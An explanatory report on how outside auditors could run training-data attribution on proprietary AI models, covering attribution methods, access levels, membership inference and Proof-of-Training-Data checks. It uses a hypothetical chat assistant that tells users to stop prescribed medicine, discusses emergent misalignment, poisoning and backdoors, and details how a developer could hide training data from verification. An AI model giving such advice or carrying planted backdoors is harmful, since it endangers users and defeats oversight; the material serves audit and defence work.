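# What outside auditors would need to run training-data attribution on proprietary AI models

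## What attribution measures and what an outside auditor would check

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. The example might be a web page, a chapter of a book or a sample conversation that a contractor wrote for a chatbot to imitate. The behaviour might be one answer or a pattern across thousands of answers. An attribution method gives each pair of training example and model output an attribution score, and a high score means that the example pushed the model towards that output. Developers of proprietary models keep nearly everything these methods need private, so an outside auditor has little to work with when checking a developer's account of where a behaviour came from.

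Behind the scores lies a counterfactual question: how would this output differ if the developer had left this example out of training? The literal way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining. Train a model on the full dataset D and measure the output of interest, for instance the log-probability f(D) that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Train a second model on the same data minus the example z, measure again, and subtract:

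effect of z = f(D) − f(D without z)

A positive result means that z made the harmful answer likelier.

### How training works, and why nobody retrains for every example

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step of training, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a small group of examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the error. A per-example gradient is the same calculation for a single example. The program also uses running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, to set each step, so the same example can change the weights a lot at one point in training and very little at another. From time to time, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

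Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, which uses most of the data, the model learns to predict the next word in web text, books and code. Post-training then turns the model into a usable product, partly through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. A model's training record consists of the data, their order, the code, the settings and the random seeds used to produce the model.

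Leave-one-out retraining on a dataset of N examples takes N + 1 training runs. With ten thousand fine-tuning conversations and an hour per run, that comes to nearly fourteen months of machine time. A pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents, and one run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Randomness increases the number of runs needed, because two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, and the effect of a single document is usually too small to detect against that variation unless the experimenter averages over several runs.

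Leave-one-out also has a flaw that more compute can't fix. If a dataset holds 500 near-copies of the same bad advice, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each copy scores about zero even though the 500 together caused the behaviour. Removing all 500 together would show their effect and would take one extra training run.

Practical methods fall into two families. Retraining-based methods reduce the number of training runs needed. The experimenter trains hundreds or thousands of models, each on a random portion of the data, records the output of interest for each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output based on which examples were present. An example's score is its weight in the formula. These scores describe what a training recipe does on average, and the model the developer released may differ from that average.

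Gradient-based methods take an existing model and compare its gradient for the harmful answer with its gradient for each training example. An example scores high if the two gradients point the same way, because a training step on that example would also have made the harmful answer more likely. Influence functions correct this comparison for curvature (how sharply the error changes as the weights move in different directions), while other methods add up the comparison over a series of checkpoints. All of these methods avoid retraining, but they are less accurate because they only approximate what retraining would show, and because researchers first derived the mathematics for models far simpler than today's.

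### A disputed batch and three audit jobs

Suppose a company's chat assistant has been telling some users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The company investigates and publicly reports that it used attribution to trace the behaviour to batch 17, a set of 5,000 sample conversations bought from a contractor for fine-tuning. It has deleted the batch and retrained the assistant.

The finding may be right, but it conveniently puts the blame on a supplier, and such a habit could have other sources. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar incident, in which a financial assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The candidate causes include a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted entry in the documents that the assistant looks up, hostile instructions inserted into its prompt and a model update. Attribution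 scores only training examples, and it always ranks some batch highest, whatever the cause. It can therefore implicate the fine-tuning set, but it cannot weigh that set against the document store or the prompt.

An auditor could take on three different jobs here, and they call for different access.

Running attribution independently is the most demanding option. The auditor picks the method, chooses the harmful answers to explain and scores the whole fine-tuning set, since a high score for batch 17 means little without scores for the other batches. Gradient-based methods require the weights and the data together, and some also require checkpoints and optimizer states. Retraining-based methods require the data, the training code, the pretrained model that fine-tuning started from and a lot of computing power. With this access, the auditor can contradict the developer by reporting, for example,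 that batch 9 scores higher than batch 17.

Reproducing the developer's published attribution is a narrower check, in which the auditor reruns the analysis with the developer's code and inputs to see whether the scores match. This catches invented numbers and mistakes in reporting the results, but not a bad analysis. The rerun returns the same misleading scores if the method is poor or if the developer picked the dozen harmful answers that made batch 17 look worst.

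An auditor doesn't need an attribution method to check whether the files a developer provides are the ones the model was trained on. A developer could add bad conversations to one batch after training, or leave another batch off the list. The attribution scores would then be calculated correctly, but from a false training record. To check the record, the auditor would use logs, fingerprints of the data files taken at the time of training, and checkpoints against which to replay part of the run.

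An auditor could test the claim about batch 17 directly by fine-tuning the same pretrained model a few times without that batch and checking whether the bad advice goes away. This takes few enough runs to be practical, unlike leave-one-out over 5,000 conversations. But it tests only a batch that somebody has already named, and it too depends on a genuine record, because a run without batch 17 shows little if the other batches are not the originals.

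### Names for access

The usual terms for auditors' access come from software testing, which distinguishes black-, grey- and white-box access by how much of a system's interior the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) added "outside-the-box" access to the data, code and documents around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026), which proposes third-party audits of the leading AI companies, uses the same four terms. The table gives their definitions and what each kind of access would allow in the case of batch 17.

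| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the case of batch 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the model's outputs | See whether the assistant still gives the bad advice |
| Grey-box | Also a partial view inside, such as written-out reasoning, sampling probabilities or some activations (the network's intermediate values) | Measure how likely the bad advice is, even when it does not appear |
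| White-box | Also the weights, all activations and the architecture | Compute the gradient of the bad advice |
| Outside-the-box | Relevant training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs, custom fine-tuning | Read batch 17 and compare it with other batches; run attribution if white-box access comes with it |

Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, but outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor can have either the weights or the training data without the other. Running a gradient-based method on the real model requires both. An auditor with only the weights can compute the gradient of the harmful answer but has no training examples to compare it with. Casper and colleagues' table of audit techniques lists evaluating the data as impossible at every level of model access, including white-box, and possible only with outside-the-box access.

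*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because outputs are concrete evidence about the system being examined. Queries alone can show whether the assistant still gives the bad advice, but they cannot establish where the advice came from. Resources aside, deeper access is hard to get because it brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, according to the same paper. Independent attribution requires close to that level of access.

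The terms are less settled than the table suggests, because sources disagree on whether white-box access includes training data. Brundage and colleagues treat training data as separate from white-box access in their table of access levels, but their glossary includes it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data and checkpoints in their definition, so they list attribution as a white-box technique. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes white-box access as typically excluding training data. A developer could therefore promise an auditor "white-box access" and meet one of these definitions without sharing any training data.

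Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, avoid some of this confusion by separating access to the model from information about it. They then combine the two into three levels:

- AL1: black-box access with minimal information. On training data, that means matters such as excluded topics and sources.
- AL2: grey-box access with substantial information, such as the share of the data that is dual-use (open to both peaceful and harmful application).
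- AL3: white-box access, including gradients, with comprehensive information. This covers the make-up of the dataset, the way the developer selected and filtered it, and "controlled querying of datasets".

The scheme is meant for testing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and is only loosely suited to attribution. Knowing what share of a dataset is dual-use does not help with batch 17. Only AL3 includes access to both gradients and data, and even there the auditor can query the data but does not necessarily get a copy. Charnock and colleagues also list checkpoints under black-box access, but they mean permission to query earlier versions of the model, and an attribution method that sums over checkpoints needs the weights. Neither their tables of access nor Brundage and colleagues' longer list of access types includes optimizer states.

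Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors typically get subsets of the training data. They assume that what they sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor might well receive batch 17, but would have to trust that no worse batch exists. AAL-3 adds white-box access to all models, the training data and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin. Independent attribution and a check of the record would require roughly this level of access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 not yet feasible, but thought it might become so in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They loosely estimated that each engagement would cost several million dollars a year.

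### What auditors get in late 2026

Outside evaluators get far less access than these schemes would give them. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, and that most use the same interface as ordinary customers. They knew of deeper arrangements with government institutes in the United States and Britain and with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Those arrangements were limited to querying models (some without the usual safety training), reading some internal documents and written-out reasoning, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company. None of the three audit jobs is possible with that access. Developers themselves value the information they withhold, and Brundage and colleagues cite, among other evidence for this, Anthropic's 2023 work on tracing model outputs to training data with influence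 functions.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish, subject to redactions that critics already dispute. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports the proposal and notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. That seems right for attribution, because a directory of training files is of little use without someone who knows which files went into which training run.

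The largest change is in who does the auditing. On 29 September 2026, the White House released a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its four parts are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal described the accord as "morally binding" and said federal legislation could follow (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

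The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they were added in early December. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

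None of these commitments mentions training data, weights or checkpoints. The audits are meant to establish whether safety controls work, and an auditor could do that in good faith without opening a training file. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also doesn't settle who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs an assurance firm that sells such assessments, so she has a stake in stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open. Each company and its auditor must negotiate access themselves. Developers that open non-public material to outsiders have usually done so under custom contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the public rarely sees the terms.

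## The training corpus, and how to tell whether the disclosed one is real

An attribution method can only rank the examples it receives. If the developer leaves a document out of the files it hands over, that document gets no score and another ranks first. Nobody can reconstruct the full list of training documents from a model's weights. Other missing inputs do less damage. An auditor without the real weights can train a proxy model, and an auditor without intermediate checkpoints can use a method that needs only the final one. Both workarounds reduce accuracy, but the auditor can still score the documents.

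Researchers who study models with public weights already face this problem. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied why fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They wanted to find the pretraining documents behind this tendency in four models. Because the models' pretraining data is not public, they ranked a million web documents from an open corpus instead. The top results were stories about villains and domination, which is a plausible answer, but an outsider can't tell whether any of the four models trained on those pages. *DataDignity* (2026) similarly warns that a high rank from its own method for finding source documents is evidence within the candidate corpus, not proof of cause.

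### Without the corpus, only membership inference remains

An auditor without the corpus can still test whether the developer trained on a suspect document, which is called membership inference. The usual approach is to measure how well the model predicts the document, because training on a text makes it more predictable. But some texts, such as stock legal notices, are easy to predict whether or not that particular copy was in the training data.

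*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a membership inference test can't support an accusation that a model trained on a particular document. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a model that did not train on the document. Estimating that rate requires the exact contents of the training set or a retrained model, and outsiders have neither. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that the tests often mistake close neighbours of a training example for training examples. Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from watermarked data, from training text extracted from the model, and from "canary" data on which an accuser can run a sound test. Watermarks and canaries have to be in place before training, so an auditor who arrives after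 an incident is too late to add them.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on a known set of documents with the same model trained without them, which outsiders normally can't do. The study used OLMo 2, a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, training order and checkpoints. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then re-ran one official stage of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, 50 billion tokens long, with the chosen documents included (a token is a word or a piece of one). The institute's own run, which had the same seed and otherwise identical data, provided the model trained without those documents.

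Even with this comparison, a single document seen once was very hard to identify. The main test caught 3.8% of training documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. Setting thresholds separately for each subject area and standardising the scores raised this to 31.4%. A random training document outscored a random unseen one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests that used no reference model stayed within seven percentage points of guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports less than 70% on the same measure in practical settings, even with many reference models.

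Membership inference is much easier for collections of documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a group of documents four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Batch 17, which the company blames for the bad medical advice, is far larger, with 5,000 conversations. With comparable unused conversations and a close reference model, an auditor could probably confirm that the company trained on it. But the company already acknowledges this, and membership inference can't settle the actual dispute, which is whether another batch contributed more to the bad advice.

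### What a usable record contains

The auditor needs the token sequences the model was trained on, in the order they were used. A folder of web pages and contractor files is not enough.

| Part of the record | Why attribution needs it |
|---|---|
| Documents as tokenised | The training program cuts documents up and packs them into fixed-length chunks, and gradients depend on the result |
| Order and batch membership | To match each example with the weights at the time, and to replay part of the run |
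| Repeats | To count every exposure to the same text |
| Filtering and mixture decisions | To know what the developer removed and how heavily it weighted each source |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | To score the examples that shape the assistant's manner; preference data are pairs of answers with a label for the better one |
| Synthetic data | To score text that another model wrote, and to trace it to that model and its prompts |
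| Reinforcement-learning attempts and rewards | To score what the model itself wrote during training, with the reward for each attempt |

The stage that Banaei and colleagues re-ran shows the detail involved. It consists of 23,852 updates, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. They could put a document in a chosen position only because the seed let them reconstruct the position of all 12.2 million chunks. The effect of a scientific paper on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of times it appeared, up to 32 appearances. The effect also depended on when a document appeared. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, it had shrunk to at most 21% of its measured peak by the end of the stage.

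Synthetic data need particular care because a rewritten text can have different effects from its source. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villain stories they had retrieved, which did not reliably produce misalignment. Training on the same content did produce misalignment after a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses. A record that listed only the original stories would omit the text that caused the misalignment.

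The pretraining set is hard to reconstruct mainly because of its size. For the largest OLMo 2 chat model, it holds about 3.1 billion documents, compared with 1.7 million for all the post-training data. An auditor has to recover the outcome of every filter and sampling rule applied to billions of pages, and a later version of the filtering code may keep different pages.

Reinforcement learning is harder still, because its data do not exist before the run. The model generates its own attempts at each task, and its weights are updated before it generates the next ones. If the developer doesn't save those attempts, the auditor has to regenerate them from the weights the model had at that point in training. In a small experiment in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), the logs had kept only hashes (short fingerprints) of the attempts, so Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved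 checkpoint.

The replacements were unreliable. Nautiyal used rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer one nonsense word with another, then tested whether attribution could pick out the attempts that showed this behaviour. On one checkpoint, the method ranked an attempt with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time. On a fresh set of attempts from the same checkpoint, it did so 53% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

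Saving the attempts would have solved only part of the problem. When Nautiyal scored whole training steps, the methods identified which steps had updated the model but not which attempts within them carried the behaviour. Ranking steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, worked about as well. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning as a critical gap in attribution research.

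### How a withheld source shifts the blame

Suppose the company also fine-tuned its assistant on posts from a wellness forum where people urge each other to stop taking their prescribed medicines, but left the forum out of the record it disclosed. Batch 17 contains conversations in which a doctor explains how to come off a medicine safely. These conversations share some vocabulary with the forum posts, so their gradients partly overlap. The numbers below are invented.

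| Source | Total attribution score | Share with the full record | Share with the forum withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness forum | 60 | 75% | Not listed |
| Batch 17 | 12 | 15% | 60% |
| Batch 9 | 5 | 6% | 25% |
| Everything else | 3 | 4% | 15% |

Batch 17 has the same score in both cases. If the method simply compares gradients, an example's score does not depend on which others are in the list. But batch 17 now ranks first and accounts for most of the remaining total, so a report that gives only ranks or percentages will make it look like the main cause.

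Retraining-based methods can go wrong in a different way, by inflating the score itself. Say that batch 17 really adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the bad advice and the forum adds 1.0. The developer supplies results from many training runs, but the forum was present in 90% of the runs that included batch 17 and in only 10% of the others. An auditor who knows nothing about the forum compares runs with and without batch 17 and finds a difference of

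0.2 + 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.0

which is five times the true effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

There is evidence that documents similar to the training data can be mistaken for it. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a model's training data and found that papers they had not inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 units of log-probability per token. Inserted papers gained a further 0.023. Most of the increase in an inserted paper's predictability therefore came from training on similar material.

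Attribution methods can also confuse the two when the true source is in the corpus. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK recovered about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered under 10%. EK-FAC, a way of approximating influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions, TRAK's result dropped to nearly zero.

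They also found a partial remedy. The evidence for a fact usually sits in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document dilutes it. When they changed how they computed gradients and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. This makes look-alikes less of a problem, but only when the real source is on the list.

An auditor who suspects a gap in the disclosed data can fine-tune the original pretrained model on that data alone, several times, and check whether the bad advice appears. In the example, it would probably appear only weakly or not at all, because three quarters of the influence toward it came from the forum. That result would show that something was missing from the disclosed data or settings, but it wouldn't identify what was missing.

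### What open corpora have made possible

Attribution over pretraining data works at a useful scale when the whole corpus is available. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and scored all 365 million passages in the collection. Their method, TrackStar, computes the gradient for each passage, corrects it using the optimizer state and an estimate of curvature, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length. An auditor of such a model could store these compressed gradients once and compare every new output with them. The gradients took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens of text.

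Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on about 5,400 factual prompts. To check whether a retrieved passage mattered, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with one in its top ten for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

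Some of the other passages TrackStar retrieved make sense on inspection. For a question about a man's native language, it retrieved a passage that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others look like noise, such as a podcast announcement about comics that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. In a dispute, an influential document may look unrelated to the model's output, and the company could dismiss it as an error, sometimes correctly.

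*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) covers far more text because it does not measure influence. It finds long word sequences from a model's answer in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 chat model, it searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It uses a sorted index of the corpus, so it needs neither gradients nor weights. Liu and colleagues say that a match should not be read as a cause of the answer.

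Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method, because every new name broke the match. Exact matching would also miss bad medical advice that the assistant had learned from batch 17 and then reworded.

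The largest test on fine-tuning data is closer to what the batch 17 audit would need. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applied influence functions to OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with the public fine-tuning conversations as candidates. Full pretraining corpora are still harder to cover. At TrackStar's storage per passage, an index with one entry for each of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take about 750 terabytes, and auditors would also need the computing power to calculate the gradients.

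### Proof-of-Training-Data

All of this work relies on a corpus that the developer published in good faith. A company under investigation has a reason to edit its records, so the auditor needs a way to test them against the model.

The idea of a checkable training record goes back to Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeats a few stretches of training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. The scheme guards against a thief who wants to fake a training run with less computation than a real one takes. A developer hiding data is harder to guard against, since it did the training and has plenty of computing power.

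In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a plan for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. The plan assumes a developer who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The developer must keep a transcript of each run, which inspectors compare with snapshots of the weights logged by the chips. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then worked out how to test such a transcript, a problem they call Proof-of-Training-Data.

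The developer first gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The data between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. The auditor has to establish that training on each segment turns one checkpoint into the next, and that the developer could not have found a different dataset that leads to the same final weights.

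The second requirement is why the developer must fix the random seed in a special way before training:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining the results end to end, and r is a number the developer picks to allow several runs on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes a single character in one document, the formula gives a different seed and an unrelated order, which no longer fits the checkpoints. Because the seed sets the order, the developer also can't arrange documents to steer the weights towards a chosen result. A developer that trained with an ordinary seed can't add this protection afterwards.

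Next the auditor tests for memorization, using the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The held-out documents come from the same dataset, but the developer did not train on them. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Then M rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that d was in the segment between them. One document proves little, as Banaei and colleagues' results confirm, but a segment has a great many. If the claimed order is false, about half of the sampled documents will show a rise above the median for the training data. If it is true, clearly more than half will.

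A variant of the test detects when a developer claims to have used data it skipped. The auditor finds the 10th percentile of the rises among held-out documents. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below it. If 4% of a segment's documents do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. Because this figure is an upper limit, the auditor uses it to choose which segments to investigate.

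Finally, the auditor retrains selected segments. These include any that looked suspicious in the earlier tests and some chosen at random. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, the auditor trains on the listed data, arrives at new weights Ŵᵢ and compares them with the developer's Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units on average and the two results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%.

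The error is rarely zero even for an honest developer. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding. Over a whole run these differences build up, so two otherwise identical runs end with different weights. Retraining only a short segment from a saved checkpoint keeps the differences small. The auditor repeats an honest segment a few times and sets the tolerance based on how much the results vary. The check will miss a hidden change whose effect is smaller than this variation. The auditor also needs the optimizer state from the start of the segment and hardware that can reproduce the original training.

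### What the tests caught, and what they missed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, giving 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. They then tested whether they could cheat by misreporting the training data.

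A developer could join the first half of one run to the second half of another to hide everything in the missing part. When researchers tried this, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they disguised a gap with made-up checkpoints that moved smoothly between two real ones, the loss looked normal but the memorization pattern was missing. The test also reliably distinguished an honest segment from one missing as little as 5% of its data, using a 1% sample.

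Hidden additions were the main difficulty. Choi and colleagues added extra data to a single segment of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. The memorization test didn't detect either addition, because the auditor can't test documents that aren't on the list. The additions made the weights move further than usual in that segment, and retraining it exposed them. But a developer could hide that movement by skipping some of the declared data at the same time, or avoid a visible jump by adding only a little.

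Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take about 1.3% of the original training compute. The auditor needs the loss for four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments takes a further 5.6% or so of the run's compute, about four times as much as all the new tests together. If only one segment contains hidden data, an auditor who retrains three at random has a one-in-six chance of picking it.

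Choi and colleagues state that their method doesn't catch small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). It can also miss small direct edits to the weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute a seed from data the model hasn't generated yet.

A few thousand bad conversations slipped into pretraining could easily go unnoticed, then. Fine-tuning is easier to check. If the run takes an hour, as in the earlier example, the auditor can repeat all of it from the pretrained model and compare the results. The 5,000 conversations of batch 17 would be a large part of such a run, so their absence from the record should be hard to hide. But this checks only the fine-tuning, and the bad advice could still come from something in pretraining.

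### Recording every step

More recent work has looked for less demanding checks and for ways to catch the additions. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models are slightly better at predicting text they saw later in training, which leaves a faint trace of the entire training order in their predictions. They measured the correlation between training order and how well the model predicted each text for more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of such a correlation in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million.

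The test was designed to show that someone had copied a model, but an auditor could use it to connect a deployed model to a claimed training run. It needs only the training order and the probabilities that the model gives to the text. It would expose a record invented from scratch, but a record that is 99% true would pass, because the correlation between order and probability comes from the bulk of the data. A dishonest developer could also measure the probabilities first and write down an order to match, so the auditor needs proof that the order was recorded before training.

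Keeping a log is one way to get such proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records, for each step or checkpoint, which documents the model trained on and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. Each entry is chained to the last, so the developer can't alter an old one without detection. But a developer that enters false document names from the start will still have a consistent ledger. To check the training itself, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs records with re-running part of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *OVIG* (2026) instead checks differences in the gradients, with a measured allowance for harmless numerical variation.

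*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines the log with re-running. At every training step, the system records fingerprints of the data, of the optimizer state, and of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps on the developer's machines while training continues. A developer that trains on undeclared data must either falsify a step, which the system may catch by repeating it, or change the weights between steps, which breaks the chain of fingerprints.

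Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across chips, it lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The system is best suited to split runs because it can do its copying while the chips exchange data. With 1% of steps repeated, it almost always detected data added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research has found sufficient to poison a model. It also caught the additions that the 2023 memorization tests miss. Zero-knowledge proofs of training could in principle give stronger guarantees, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for models of this size.

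The chance of catching a developer depends on how many training steps it falsifies. If repeating a step is the only way to detect that it is false, and auditors repeat a random 1% of steps, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. A developer that hides 5,000 conversations in a fine-tuning run, training on 64 at a time, would falsify about 78 steps and have a 54% chance of getting caught. Repeating 5% of the steps would raise that to 98%, which is practical in a short run. Spreading the conversations over more steps would make detection more likely.

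The guarantee also depends on trusting the software that signs the records. It runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or tamper with its code, which they have deliberately obscured. That is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and a motive to cheat. The system also has to be running during training, so it can't help with models that already exist. Nor does it check how the training data was produced. In reinforcement learning, it could confirm that the model trained on a certain set of attempts and rewards, but not that the declared scoring rule produced those rewards.

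A fingerprint also can't confirm the names on the files. It can show that the company trained on a particular set of 5,000 conversations, but not that they came from the contractor the company blames. To confirm the source, the auditor would need the delivery records and probably a conversation with the contractor.

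## The weights, gradients, checkpoints and optimizer states that attribution uses

An auditor who has the genuine training examples still has to score them, and gradient-based methods do this using the model's internal values. Some methods need only the final weights. Others retrace the training run and need the weights from many points along it, and two of the most accurate also need the optimizer state at every step. A developer can hand over the final weights at any time, but can provide an optimizer state from the middle of a run only if it saved one or can repeat the run exactly.

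### Influence functions

The influence function is an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without any retraining. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, derive it by starting from a fully trained model, in which the pulls of all the training examples on the weights cancel out. If one example z then counts for slightly less, the pulls no longer cancel, and the weights shift until they do. The formula estimates how far the weights shift and how much that changes the output:

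score(z) = (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here N is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the loss on z, and q is the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer, both taken at the final weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by qᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts an example's pull on the weights into the distance they move. Suppose example z has a pull of 1 in each of two directions, and the loss has a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The weights move 1/10 = 0.1 in the first direction and 1/0.1 = 10 in the second, which is a hundred times as far, because the other examples offer less resistance there.

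This derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, which isn't true of large language models. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that always has an inverse. The bigger obstacle is the Hessian's size, which is a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that avoids building the full matrix, but it can take thousands of steps for each output.

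The EK-FAC approximation makes the calculation practical. It treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the values entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. These simplifications bias the result in a way that extra computing power does not remove.

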